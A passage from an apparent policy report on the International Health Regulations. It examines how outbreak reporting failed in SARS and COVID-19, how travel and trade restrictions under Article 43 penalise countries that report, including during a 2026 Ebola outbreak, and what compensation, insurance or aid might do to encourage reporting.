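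In its *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly asks the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for declaring emergencies and to review it regularly with member states. A published method could address much of the inconsistency that Mullen and colleagues found, as long as committees also explained how they used it.

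## How reporting failed in SARS and COVID-19

China has twice been the first country to face a new coronavirus that later spread abroad. The Regulations did not require governments to report SARS when it appeared in 2002. By the time COVID-19 appeared in 2019, they did require governments to report such an outbreak, but WHO first heard of it from a website, an email from Taiwan and a public notice posted by the city of Wuhan.

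### SARS, when there was no duty to report

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. Apparently unlinked cases soon appeared in other cities in the province. Under the secrecy rules of the time, an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry or a body it had authorized announced it. Provincial experts investigated in January, but doctors elsewhere learned little from them.

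On 10 February 2003 ProMED published a reader's question about deaths in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, and WHO asked the Chinese government about similar rumours. China reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day, 87 days after the first patient fell ill. WHO said about 30% of the cases were in health workers.

Three days later the health ministry considered the outbreak to be "coming under control", according to WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003). This view had some basis, because new cases in Guangdong had peaked in the first week of February. But the province had counted 1,454 cases by the end of April. On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangzhou checked in to a hotel in Hong Kong, where he infected guests who carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

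China did not break the Regulations by waiting to report SARS. The 1969 rules, as they stood in 2003, covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Chinese investigators had ruled out plague by mid-February, so the rules did not apply. *Bat-Borne Coronaviruses in Jordan and Saudi Arabia* attributes the repeated delays in revising that list to worries about trade. Both the law and the officials therefore failed, and other governments shared responsibility for the law.

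The concealment in Beijing was more deliberate. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said the capital had 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to two television stations that a single military hospital had 60 patients and seven deaths, and *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April. Military hospitals did not report to the city's health bureau, so some civilian officials may not have known the true number. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the mayor.

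WHO had meanwhile acted on its own. The Hong Kong SARS Expert Committee's *Chronology* shows that on 12 March WHO advised hospitals to isolate patients whose pneumonia might be linked to the outbreaks in Hanoi and Hong Kong. By 15 March it had a case definition that any doctor could use, based on high fever, a respiratory symptom, and either contact with a patient or travel to an affected area. On 2 April, the day a WHO team finally got permission to visit Guangdong, WHO advised travellers to postpone unnecessary trips there and to Hong Kong. It later extended the advice to Beijing and Toronto.

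The 1969 rules gave WHO no clear authority to issue such advice, especially about a disease they did not list, but Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, issued it anyway. By July health workers had stopped the disease from spreading. WHO counted 8,098 cases and 774 deaths, and later revised the number of cases to 8,096.

### COVID-19, when there was a duty

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, gives the fullest public chronology of the disease's first months. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led the inquiry, which WHO's member states had requested.

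| Date | What happened | Rule then in force |
|---|---|---|
| 24–30 December 2019 | Wuhan doctors send samples to private laboratories, which find signs of a SARS-like coronavirus. The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices. | Local offices must be able to report unusual illness upwards at once (Annex 1) |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak from ProMED, from Taiwan and from a public bulletin by the city. | The state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment (Article 6) |
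| 1–3 January 2020 | WHO requests information on 1 January and formal verification on 3 January. Chinese officials brief it on 44 cases on 3 January. | The state must give a first reply within 24 hours (Article 10) |
| 2–11 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome on 2 January. A Shanghai team's sequence becomes public on 11 January. | The state must send timely details, including laboratory results (Article 6), and all relevant information on an unusual event (Article 7) |
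| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus passes between people and has infected health workers. | The same duties |
| 22–23 January | The Emergency Committee splits on whether to recommend an emergency. Wuhan locks down. | The Director-General decides, after considering the committee's advice (Article 12) |
| 30 January | Tedros declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. | States do not have to follow his recommendations (Article 15) |
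| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries. | None; the word had no meaning in the Regulations |

### What Wuhan officials suppressed

Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the illness on the messaging service WeChat on 30 December. City officials summoned him and made him apologize for spreading a rumour, as *Corona Virus (COVID-19) “Infodemic” and Emerging Issues through a Data Lens* recounts. Li died of COVID-19 in February. In March a central government inquiry found that the police had been wrong to reprimand him.

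News still travelled privately. Jeremy Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, had phoned him. Farrar assumed afterwards that the centre would make an announcement within 48 hours, and told colleagues there was nothing for Wellcome to do yet. Instead he heard rumours of infected hospital workers and reports that police were cracking down on people who tried to share information.

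It is harder to tell how much the city hid from the capital. The first team of experts from Beijing arrived on 31 December, so national officials knew of the outbreak within about a day of the city's notices. They may not have known how many health workers were ill, or how many patients had never been near the seafood market that officials first suspected. Around 11 January, one of the visiting experts, Wang Guangfa, said the spread was "controlled", according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. He soon caught the disease himself, which makes it more likely that he believed what he said.

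Even an honest count of COVID-19 cases in early January 2020 would have been far too low. The Panel's companion narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), points out that doctors had no test at first and that 17–20% of infected people never develop symptoms.

The study protocol *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* separates a state's capacity to report from its willingness. Reporting failed in Ituri in 2026 mostly for lack of capacity, because the test was unsuitable. Wuhan had the capacity, since its doctors noticed the cluster and commercial laboratories identified the type of virus within days, but officials then punished people for talking about it.

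### What the state withheld from WHO

A published genome lets laboratories anywhere design a test. WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the sequence became public. If China had released the sequence from the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 January, foreign laboratories might have had a test by about 5 January, eight days earlier than they did.

The Shanghai team had submitted its sequence to GenBank, an open database, on 5 January, but the sequence was not public for another six days. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported, from internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings, that several government laboratories had also sequenced the virus. A confidential order from the National Health Commission had forbidden them to publish without permission. If this is right, much of the delay came from decisions by national officials rather than ignorance in Beijing.

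Patient data came slowly too. WHO received a more complete list of cases on 16 January, almost two weeks after the first briefing. It reached agreement on 15 January to visit Wuhan and sent its first team on 20 January, the day Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was spreading between people.

There were earlier signs of human-to-human spread. In one family that doctors examined in late December, a woman had visited the market but her husband and son had not, and their chest scans looked similar to hers. Later studies linked only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to the market. The Independent Panel judges that by the end of December the evidence pointed towards human-to-human spread, though not definitively.

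### How WHO hesitated

WHO alerted every government on 5 January, five days after it learned of the outbreak. It was more cautious in describing the danger. On 14 January it posted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of spread between people, although one of its experts said the same day that limited spread was possible. Its regional office acknowledged limited spread on 19 January.

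The Panel thinks WHO should have told countries to assume human-to-human spread unless the evidence showed otherwise. Hospitals could have followed this advice with little disruption, and WHO did recommend precautions for health workers. The advice is less clearly right for borders and schools, because some new respiratory viruses, such as MERS, spread poorly between people, and always assuming that a new one will spread would cause many false alarms. Still, WHO could have given a partial warning, and its public wording gave governments a reason to relax.

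WHO also depended on the government that was withholding the data. It could not enter Wuhan without China's consent, and the Associated Press found that WHO officials complained privately about the delays while praising China in public. The praise may have helped WHO get its visit, but it also made the reports from Wuhan seem more reliable than they were.

After the committee split on 22–23 January, Tedros waited to declare an emergency, although he could have done so despite the split, as he later did for mpox. The Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the hesitation delayed the declaration by about a week.

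In 2003 Brundtland advised against travel to Hong Kong three weeks after WHO's first global alert, without any of these procedures. The Panel complains that the 2005 rewrite "imposed new requirements" before the Director-General could act on an emergency. The comparison is a little unfair because Brundtland knew more when she acted. WHO already knew that SARS spread in hospitals in several countries, and some of those countries were sharing information freely.

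### How other states ignored the alarm

On 30 January the Emergency Committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. WHO did not use the word "pandemic" until 41 days after the declaration. Many governments took little action before then, and the Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month".

It gives two reasons for the delay. Governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences were uncertain, waiting seemed preferable to acting. Early testing made waiting look sensible. Many countries tested only people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan, so they could not detect cases among people who had not travelled there, and ministers could conclude that the virus was not spreading at home.

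The committee's advice may also have led some governments to think the outbreak was China's problem. According to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, the committee stressed thorough screening of people leaving China, which would reduce the need for restrictions elsewhere. Many governments imposed travel bans despite WHO's advice, but far fewer prepared to find and isolate cases at home.

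Some governments did act early. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen travellers. The Panel examined 28 countries and found that the ones that recognized the threat early and responded broadly fared much better. But it had picked many of the 28 for their especially good or bad results, so it is hard to measure how much early action contributed. Several of the successful countries also had experience of SARS or MERS.

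### Two reviews of the same events

A second inquiry reported on 30 April 2021, shortly before the Panel did in May. Tedros had convened this committee of experts in September 2020, chaired by the German public health official Lothar Wieler, to examine how the Regulations had worked. In a November 2020 speech, WHO's *Statement to the resumed 73rd World Health Assembly* (2020), Wieler acknowledged that some countries were reluctant to report early and needed incentives to do so.

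The two inquiries disagreed about whether the Regulations themselves were at fault. The Panel concluded that they were "a conservative instrument" and held back rapid action. It wanted WHO to have authority to publish information and send expert missions immediately. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021) found the text largely sound. It mainly criticized many states for applying the rules only in part or ignoring them, and WHO for not using all the powers it already had.

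The Review Committee has the better explanation of early January, because China would have been following the existing text if it had sent WHO everything it knew on 3 January. The Panel is more convincing about February. The declaration gave governments only advice, so those that did nothing were mostly not breaking any rule, and better compliance with the Regulations would have changed little.

Neither inquiry ruled on whether China had broken its obligations. The Panel wrote that it did not intend to assign blame, although it found "delay, hesitation, and denial" in the early response. The Panel had been more direct in its second progress report, which stated that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" in January, according to MEAWW's *How did China and WHO fail to control Covid-19?*

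In *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a *Lancet* article based on the Panel's chronology, Singh, McNab and colleagues compared events with the duties in the Regulations. They found that notification, confirmation of human-to-human spread and the declaration could all have come sooner. But they considered the slow response of many national governments the most important failure.

### Whether China broke Articles 6 and 7

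Gostin told BBC News (2021) that the outbreak was reportable and that the failure to report "clearly was a violation" of the Regulations. Republican staff of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) accused the Chinese Communist Party of deliberately and repeatedly disregarding its obligations. The staff had a political motive to blame China in an election year, but they did notice that Chinese authorities temporarily withdrew a claim to have notified WHO on 31 December. China maintains that it has reported to WHO regularly since 3 January 2020.

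The complaint about the first notification is weaker than it looks. The BBC mentions a 24-hour limit, but the 48 hours allowed for assessment come first. If national officials learned of the outbreak on 31 December, China had until 3 January, the day of its briefing. Officials could have finished the assessment sooner, since they had a cluster of severe pneumonia and signs of a SARS-like virus. At worst China was probably two or three days late. (Whether an informal briefing counts as a notification is another matter, but WHO did get the information.)

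Whether China answered WHO on time also depends on which message counts as a request for verification. If WHO's request of 1 January counts, China's answer on 3 January missed the 24-hour deadline. If only the formal Article 10 request of 3 January counts, China answered the same day.

China's conduct afterwards is much harder to defend. Article 6 requires a state to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results and the conditions that affect the spread of the disease. Article 7 has no exception for information that a government would prefer to withhold. A genome is plainly relevant to identifying a new virus, as are infections among health workers.

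This cannot be called a proven breach for three reasons. First, the Regulations set no deadline for follow-up information, so China could argue that taking nine days to share a genome was timely. The Panel's companion narrative describes some of the information-sharing duties as "too vague". Second, Article 6 covers information "available to" the state, and China could argue that Wuhan officials kept the worst facts from the national government. That is a poor defence in general international law, which treats the conduct of a city's officials as the conduct of the state, but the wording of Article 6 makes it arguable. Third, outsiders do not have the internal records that would show who knew what on which day, and no court or arbitrator has examined the case.

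On the public evidence, China probably broke its duty to keep WHO informed between 3 and 20 January, particularly if the reported order against publishing is genuine. The claim that it failed to notify WHO at all is much harder to support. Public arguments often confuse the two duties, partly because only notification has a deadline in hours.

### What earlier action might have changed

Lai and colleagues tried to estimate how much harm delay caused in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (*Nature*, 2020). They simulated daily infections in Chinese cities, using phone location data to estimate travel between them. The model included finding and isolating cases, reducing contact between people, and restricting travel between cities. They estimated that without these measures China would have had 67 times as many cases by 29 February. *China's Fight Against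 COVID-19* also cites this figure.

They then moved the start of the measures to earlier dates. The results are close to what simple arithmetic gives for an epidemic that doubles every five days:

| Measures begin earlier by | Reduction in cases, Lai and colleagues | Reduction if cases double every five days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 66% | 62% |
| Two weeks | 86% | 86% |
| Three weeks | 95% | 95% |

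Most of the benefit in the model therefore comes from the growth rate, so the estimate is only as accurate as that rate. Early case counts were poor, and estimates from other models differ. In one model described in *China's Fight Against COVID-19*, a further five-day delay would have tripled the epidemic, which implies that cases were doubling in just over three days. A comparison of real cities reported in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found a smaller effect over a shorter time. Cities that imposed several measures before their first confirmed case had 37% fewer cases in the following week than cities that waited.

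Lai and colleagues also had to assume that the same measures would have worked equally well earlier. Wuhan locked down on 23 January. Three weeks before that, on 2 January, the authorities knew of a few dozen patients and had only just sequenced the virus. It is hard to imagine any government confining a city of 11 million people on that evidence, or the residents complying as readily. Acting one week earlier is more realistic. By 16 January Thailand had confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan, but *SARS-CoV-2 infection in China* finds no systematic, large-scale measures there before 20 January.

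The 95% figure estimates the effect of China acting earlier, though it is often quoted as the effect of China's silence. China could have told WHO everything on 3 January and still waited to act. The figure also does not cover the rest of the world. Lai and colleagues estimated the true number of infections in China by the end of February at about 114,000, so a 95% reduction would still have left about 5,700. If one infected person in 1,000 had travelled abroad while infectious (a hypothetical rate), the chance of at least one exported case would have been over 99%. Other countries would have had fewer imported cases and more time to prepare, but most made little use of the time they had in February 2020.

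## Travel and trade restrictions that punish reporting

Once a government reports an outbreak, other states may turn away its citizens and goods. Article 43 of the Regulations allows this within limits, even against WHO's advice. Governments know the limits are weak, so they have to weigh the likely losses before deciding to report.

### What Article 43 allows

Article 43 governs additional health measures, meaning those that go beyond WHO's recommendations or that other articles would normally forbid. Under the text WHO circulated in 2024, a state must base such a measure on scientific principles, the available evidence of a risk to health, and any specific advice from WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, the state may rely on other available information. The measure must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than "reasonably available alternatives" that would give the appropriate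 level of protection.

A state has further duties if its measure significantly interferes with international traffic. This generally means refusing entry or departure to travellers or goods, or delaying them, for more than 24 hours, so a two-hour health check does not qualify. The state must tell WHO about the measure within 48 hours of imposing it and give its reasons, which WHO shares with other states. WHO may then ask the state to reconsider.

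The state imposing the measure must also review it within three months. A country affected by the measure can ask for consultations, and since the 2024 amendments it can do so through the Director-General. What the two sides tell each other stays confidential unless they agree otherwise.

WHO cannot cancel a travel or trade restriction. Under the relevant article of the Regulations, it can only make a request to the state imposing it, although Völkerrechtsblog describes states as having to revise or remove measures that WHO finds unjustified.

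The test of the least restrictive measure has a large loophole, because the text does not define the "appropriate" level of protection. A government that accepts a small chance of an imported case can meet its goal by monitoring travellers, but one that insists on no imported cases can argue that only a ban will do. Völkerrechtsblog cites the legal scholars Forman and Habibi, who try to narrow this loophole by reading the article together with human rights law. On their reading, a ban must also be proportionate to its benefits.

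Article 43 binds only states, so an airline that cancels flights or a tourist who stays at home does not violate it. During SARS, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, perhaps partly because of WHO's own travel advice. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* concludes that governments' decisions only partly explain why travel stopped during the West African Ebola epidemic. Even if every state obeyed Article 43, a country that reported an outbreak would still lose money.

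### When reporting pays

Suppose a government knows of an outbreak and cares only about money. If it reports, it receives help worth H and loses T to restrictions. If it stays silent, there is a chance q that others find out, and it then loses L, which includes both later restrictions and the damage to its reputation. Reporting is the better choice if H − T is greater than −qL, or:

H + qL > T

Let T be $500 million, H $100 million and L $600 million. The government then gains by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. Changing the amounts moves this threshold:

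| Change | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Help is worth $100 million more | 50% |
| Exposure costs $200 million more | 50% |
| Restrictions cost $100 million less, but only for a government that reports | 50% |
| Restrictions cost $100 million less, whether the government reports or is caught | 60% |

Milder restrictions do less to encourage reporting if governments that hide outbreaks also benefit from them. Other states should therefore treat a country that reports an outbreak more gently than one caught hiding it, but they have trouble promising this in advance. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that governments conceal outbreaks because other states cannot credibly commit to avoiding excessive measures after learning of them.

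The amounts are invented, and real ministers also care about deaths at home and about their own jobs. The chance of being found out is hard to judge. A large epidemic is almost impossible to hide, but a minister may hope that a small outbreak will die out before anyone hears of it.

A government must also decide how hard to look for outbreaks. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) models this as a game between a country, its trading partners and WHO. The country chooses how much to spend on surveillance. If it finds an outbreak and reports it, WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose restrictions, which the paper calls sanctions. The country reports only if the help reduces its expected loss from an epidemic by more than the restrictions cost.

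Suppose help would lower the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 20%, and an epidemic would cost $2 billion. The help is then worth $600 million. If sanctions cost $500 million, the country is $100 million better off for having found the outbreak. If they cost $300 million, it is $300 million better off. With a 5% chance of an outbreak each year, a programme that raises the chance of detection by ten percentage points is worth $500,000 a year in the first case and $1.5 million in the second. If sanctions cost more than $600 million, the programme is worth nothing, because the country would not report what it found. (The model assumes that a country cannot contain an outbreak alone. Most governments can do something without help, so they have some reason to look even if they plan to keep quiet.)

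Malani and Laxminarayan also find that sanctions on countries that have not reported an outbreak can encourage reporting, because those countries then have less to lose by reporting one. In 2005, for example, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries before those countries had found bird flu in their flocks. Such bans are unfair to countries that have no outbreak.

Better tests may discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. When trading partners trust a positive result more, they react to it more harshly, and they also relax more when a country reports nothing. The 2007 paper applies similar reasoning to rumours, but the published version, Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), finds unofficial reports less likely to discourage disclosure. Both results are theoretical, and the benefits of better tests can easily outweigh this effect, as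 the two weeks lost to an unsuitable test in Ituri suggest. Malani and Laxminarayan see the same problem in companies that discover defects in their products, and AI developers could face it too.

### What happened to countries that reported

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Malani and Laxminarayan put the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health care and lost work. After India reported plague in 1994, airlines cancelled flights and some countries blocked Indian goods. Most estimates put India's losses between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, for an outbreak that killed about 50 people. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note, lists both episodes among the reasons that revision of the Regulations began in 1995.

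The revision did not end the practice. WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in August 2014 and advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, checked what states were doing in March and April 2015, using government websites, news reports and emails to embassies. Of the 187 states with usable information, 58 (31%) went beyond or ignored WHO's advice. Forty-three of these refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. The other 15 imposed quarantine, medical certificates or similar conditions.

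Some of these rules made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a doctor's certificate that a traveller was free of Ebola, although symptoms can take 21 days to appear and a test may miss the virus in the first days of illness. Iraq also required certificates but exempted diplomats. Going beyond WHO's advice does not by itself breach Article 43, so the figure of 58 is not a count of violations. But many of the states with bans would have struggled to show that a ban was the least restrictive measure, because 38 other states admitted the same travellers and had their health monitored.

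Bans also hampered the response to Ebola in West Africa. Incoming flights to Liberia fell from 27 a week to six, according to *Ebola*, a review of measures against the epidemic, and restrictions delayed medical supplies and health experts.

South Africa told WHO about a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Two days later Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and on 29 November the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain and the United States lifted their bans by the end of December, when Omicron was spreading widely in both countries. South African officials complained that other states were punishing them for good science.

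### The Ebola restrictions of 2026

After declaring the Bundibugyo emergency on 17 May 2026, WHO advised states not to close borders or restrict travel and trade. *Ebola Virus Disease (Bundibugyo)* (2026), from the United Nations civil aviation agency ICAO, told airlines and governments that WHO also considered entry screening outside the region unnecessary. The United States imposed its first travel ban of the outbreak on 18 May. The stated aims were to limit the risk of spread to the United States and to gain time to assess the threat, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026).

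Other governments soon followed. The Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) is the main source for the measures below, and The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026) is the source for Rwanda's.

| Government | Date in 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 May | Bars most foreigners who have recently been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan, and from 22 May permanent residents too |
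| Jordan | 19 May | Suspends entry from Congo and Uganda |
| Bahrain | 19 May | Suspends entry of foreigners from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan for 30 days |
| Bahamas | 26 May | Bars residents of the same three countries for 30 days |
| Canada | 27 May | Bars residents of the same three countries for 90 days |
| Thailand | 27 May | Requires at least 21 days of quarantine after travel from Congo or Uganda |
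| Rwanda | By the end of May | Bars foreigners who have been in Congo in the past 30 days |

South Sudan was on several of these lists, although WHO's declaration concerned only Congo and Uganda. In Malani and Laxminarayan's terms, this was a pre-emptive sanction, and it would have left the country with less to lose by reporting a first case.

The original American ban was hard to defend as the mildest effective measure. An American and a Ugandan who had spent the same week in Kampala posed the same risk, but only the American could enter the United States and be monitored. In July the United States removed part of this inconsistency by extending the ban to all travellers from Congo. Xinhua's *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo* (2026) reports that American citizens might have to wait 21 days after leaving Congo before they could board a flight home.

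The European Union followed WHO's advice and came under pressure for it. In June, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the president of the European Commission to raise concerns about travel from the affected countries. An official told reporters that transatlantic travel could suffer if Europe did not act, according to ABC News' *US urges Europe to step up travel measures to prevent spread* (2026). A country may therefore impose restrictions because it fears facing them itself.

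Uganda had more reason than most countries to object to the restrictions, because it had identified its first patient within days and reported openly. By mid-June it had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths. According to New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026), Diana Atwine, the health ministry's top official, objected that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". Tedros made the same argument in Bunia in May, and in Kampala in June he called the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary. By then KLM, the Dutch airline, had cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries' entry rules also applied to crew who had been there.

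But Uganda imposed its own restrictions on Congo, suspending direct flights, buses and boats between the two countries for 30 days, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). In October it began making citizens returning from Congo pay for 21 days of quarantine, and it turned back Congolese travellers without an essential reason to enter. Its case for restrictions was stronger than Canada's because it shares a long land border with Congo. Still, Uganda was asking other countries to trust its controls while refusing to rely on Congo's.

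Later events weakened Uganda's claim that it had kept Ebola from leaving through its territory. A Kenyan man who lived in Congo travelled through Uganda and reached Kenya on 3 October, two days before he died of Ebola. Eight of his contacts later tested positive. ABC News' *Uganda tightens Ebola border controls and requires returnees from Congo to pay* (2026) adds that Nigeria's first patient passed through Entebbe on the same day as the Kenyan. The Swiss foreign ministry believed that she had caught the virus while travelling to Uganda, but investigators had not established where. Uganda had restricted entry from Congo since May, yet these cases show that infected travellers can still cross land borders and that an open and capable government can miss them.

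### Whether fear of restrictions causes silence

In all these cases, restrictions followed a report, so it is reasonable for a government to fear them. But the cases do not show that this fear has stopped any government from reporting, since Peru, India, South Africa and Uganda all did report. Nobody can count the governments that successfully hid an outbreak, which are the ones that matter most for this question.

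The best direct evidence comes from meningitis, a dangerous infection of the lining of the brain. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly gave special attention to those from countries known for the disease. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidized vaccine to countries that could show they had an outbreak. The incentive to report thus weakened in 1988 and strengthened in 1996.

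Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, examined how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases each year from 1980 to 2002. Compared with the earlier trend, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rules, and an extra 6% started each year once vaccine was on offer. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar change. Reporting fell most steeply among countries outside the "meningitis belt", the part of Africa where large outbreaks are common. Those countries could more plausibly claim to have no cases.

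The rise after 1996 is better supported than the fall under the Saudi rules. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank from 5% to 3.4% a year and was only weakly significant, while the estimated rise grew slightly, from 6.2% to 6.6%. However, WHO standardized meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine programme began, which may explain part of the rise. The study measures whether countries reported at all in a given year, not whether they reported late. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that it does not prove causation.

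*Concealing Disease* analyzes how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It finds that delays arose from states' unwillingness to report as well as their inability to do so. Because better surveillance alone may not be enough, it recommends reducing the economic and political damage states face when they report.

Evidence from officials who report outbreaks is mixed. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 current and former trainees of field epidemiology programmes. Twenty (36%) thought that fear of economic damage had a high impact on reporting, and another 24 thought it had some. But staff shortages were the most common high-impact answer, chosen by 28 (50%). One interviewee had investigated a cholera outbreak in a tourist town that did not want to declare it officially. The sample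 is small and made up of volunteers, and much of this evidence concerns local officials who feared losing visitors and may never have considered a foreign government's entry ban.

Together, the studies make it likely that fear of losses delays some reports. They do not show how many reports are delayed, or how much of the fear comes from measures that Article 43 covers.

### What restrictions delay or prevent

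Governments would have a good answer to all this if bans kept diseases out. In the early stage of an epidemic, cutting the number of infected arrivals by a share f delays the local outbreak by roughly:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

If cases double every 4.2 days, a travel ban that blocks 90% of infected travellers delays the disease's arrival by about two weeks, and one that blocks 99% delays it by about four. The disease still arrives unless the ban stops every infected traveller or health workers use the delay to bring the reproduction number below 1.

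More detailed models give similar results. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, simulated COVID-19 in about 200 countries and territories using data on flights and local travel. They estimated that closing Wuhan on 23 January 2020 delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only about three days, because the virus had already reached other cities. The effect on other countries was larger. The number of cases China exported fell by 77% at first, but rose again within weeks.

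The study also simulated a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China. Without other measures, the cut delayed the Chinese epidemic by two weeks at most, and other countries were detecting 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. When measures inside China also reduced transmission by a quarter, that number fell to five.

Studies disagree about how well border closures worked later in 2020. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* matched countries with and without new closures and found evidence that national lockdowns slowed the virus, but none that border closures did. *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* found that total closures slowed the virus for a time, that bans aimed at particular countries did less, and that the targeted bans in place by 5 February 2020 were not enough to slow the pandemic. *Effectiveness of international border control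 measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) reviewed earlier reviews and concluded that restrictions on travellers from Wuhan probably worked briefly, that long quarantine for arrivals probably reduced transmission, and that symptom screening did little.

The strongest case for closing borders comes from islands. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared 193 jurisdictions over 2020 and 2021. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, which explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, had slightly fewer deaths than expected. The rest averaged 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Longer border closures were associated with lower excess mortality on islands but not elsewhere. The study found no consistent link between closures and economic growth, so the closures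 may have cost less than critics feared.

These results do not isolate the effect of closing borders, because the five also used quarantine, testing and contact tracing. The link on islands also weakened when Boyd and colleagues accounted for government corruption. Still, WHO's general advice against closing borders was probably wrong for a small island that could close early and completely.

Ebola is different because it spreads through direct contact, and infected people do not pass it on before they have symptoms. Otsuki and Nishiura (2016), in *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, estimated that the restrictions of August and September 2014 reduced a typical country's risk of importing a case by about 20%. Because the risk was already very low, this was a reduction of less than one percentage point. They also cite a simulation in which restrictions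 delayed outbreaks in African countries by about 30 days, which could help a neighbouring country with few isolation beds. For a distant country with good hospitals, monitoring travellers for 21 days would probably achieve most of what a ban does.

Border closures that apply to nearly all countries have the best evidence behind them and are also the least likely to discourage reporting. When New Zealand closed its border to nearly everyone, the country that had reported the virus suffered no more than any other. A travel ban on one or two countries disrupts the state that imposes it less, but among other countries it harms only those that reported, and it often comes after the virus has spread elsewhere.

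### How to make reporting cheaper

Compensation would tackle the problem most directly. In the example above, if a fund repaid $200 million of the $500 million that restrictions cost, reporting would pay once the chance of exposure exceeded one-third instead of two-thirds. The Regulations have no such fund. The Coordinating Financial Mechanism that the 2024 amendments created is meant to help states find money for core capacities and does not cover trade losses. Rich countries would need to pay for a compensation fund, and someone would have to separate the losses due to restrictions from those due to the disease or to tourists' fear of it. Overly generous payments might also lead governments to take less care to prevent outbreaks.

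Insurance could pay out faster, because the contract can set a fixed sum and a simple trigger. But the pandemic insurance scheme that the World Bank launched in 2017 paid only after a disease had killed a set number of people and spread to a second country. It paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018. To encourage early reporting, a policy would have to pay when a government notifies WHO and an independent laboratory confirms the outbreak, while there are still few deaths.

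The evidence is strongest for faster aid, since more African countries reported meningitis once a report could bring them vaccine. Aid also reduces the harm from the outbreak, which compensation does not. But it works best for diseases that already have a vaccine or treatment, and Bundibugyo virus had neither. Donors can also undo the benefit of their aid by restricting travel. By June 2026 the United States said it had given more than $200 million to fight the epidemic in Congo and Uganda, but it was also barring travellers from both countries.

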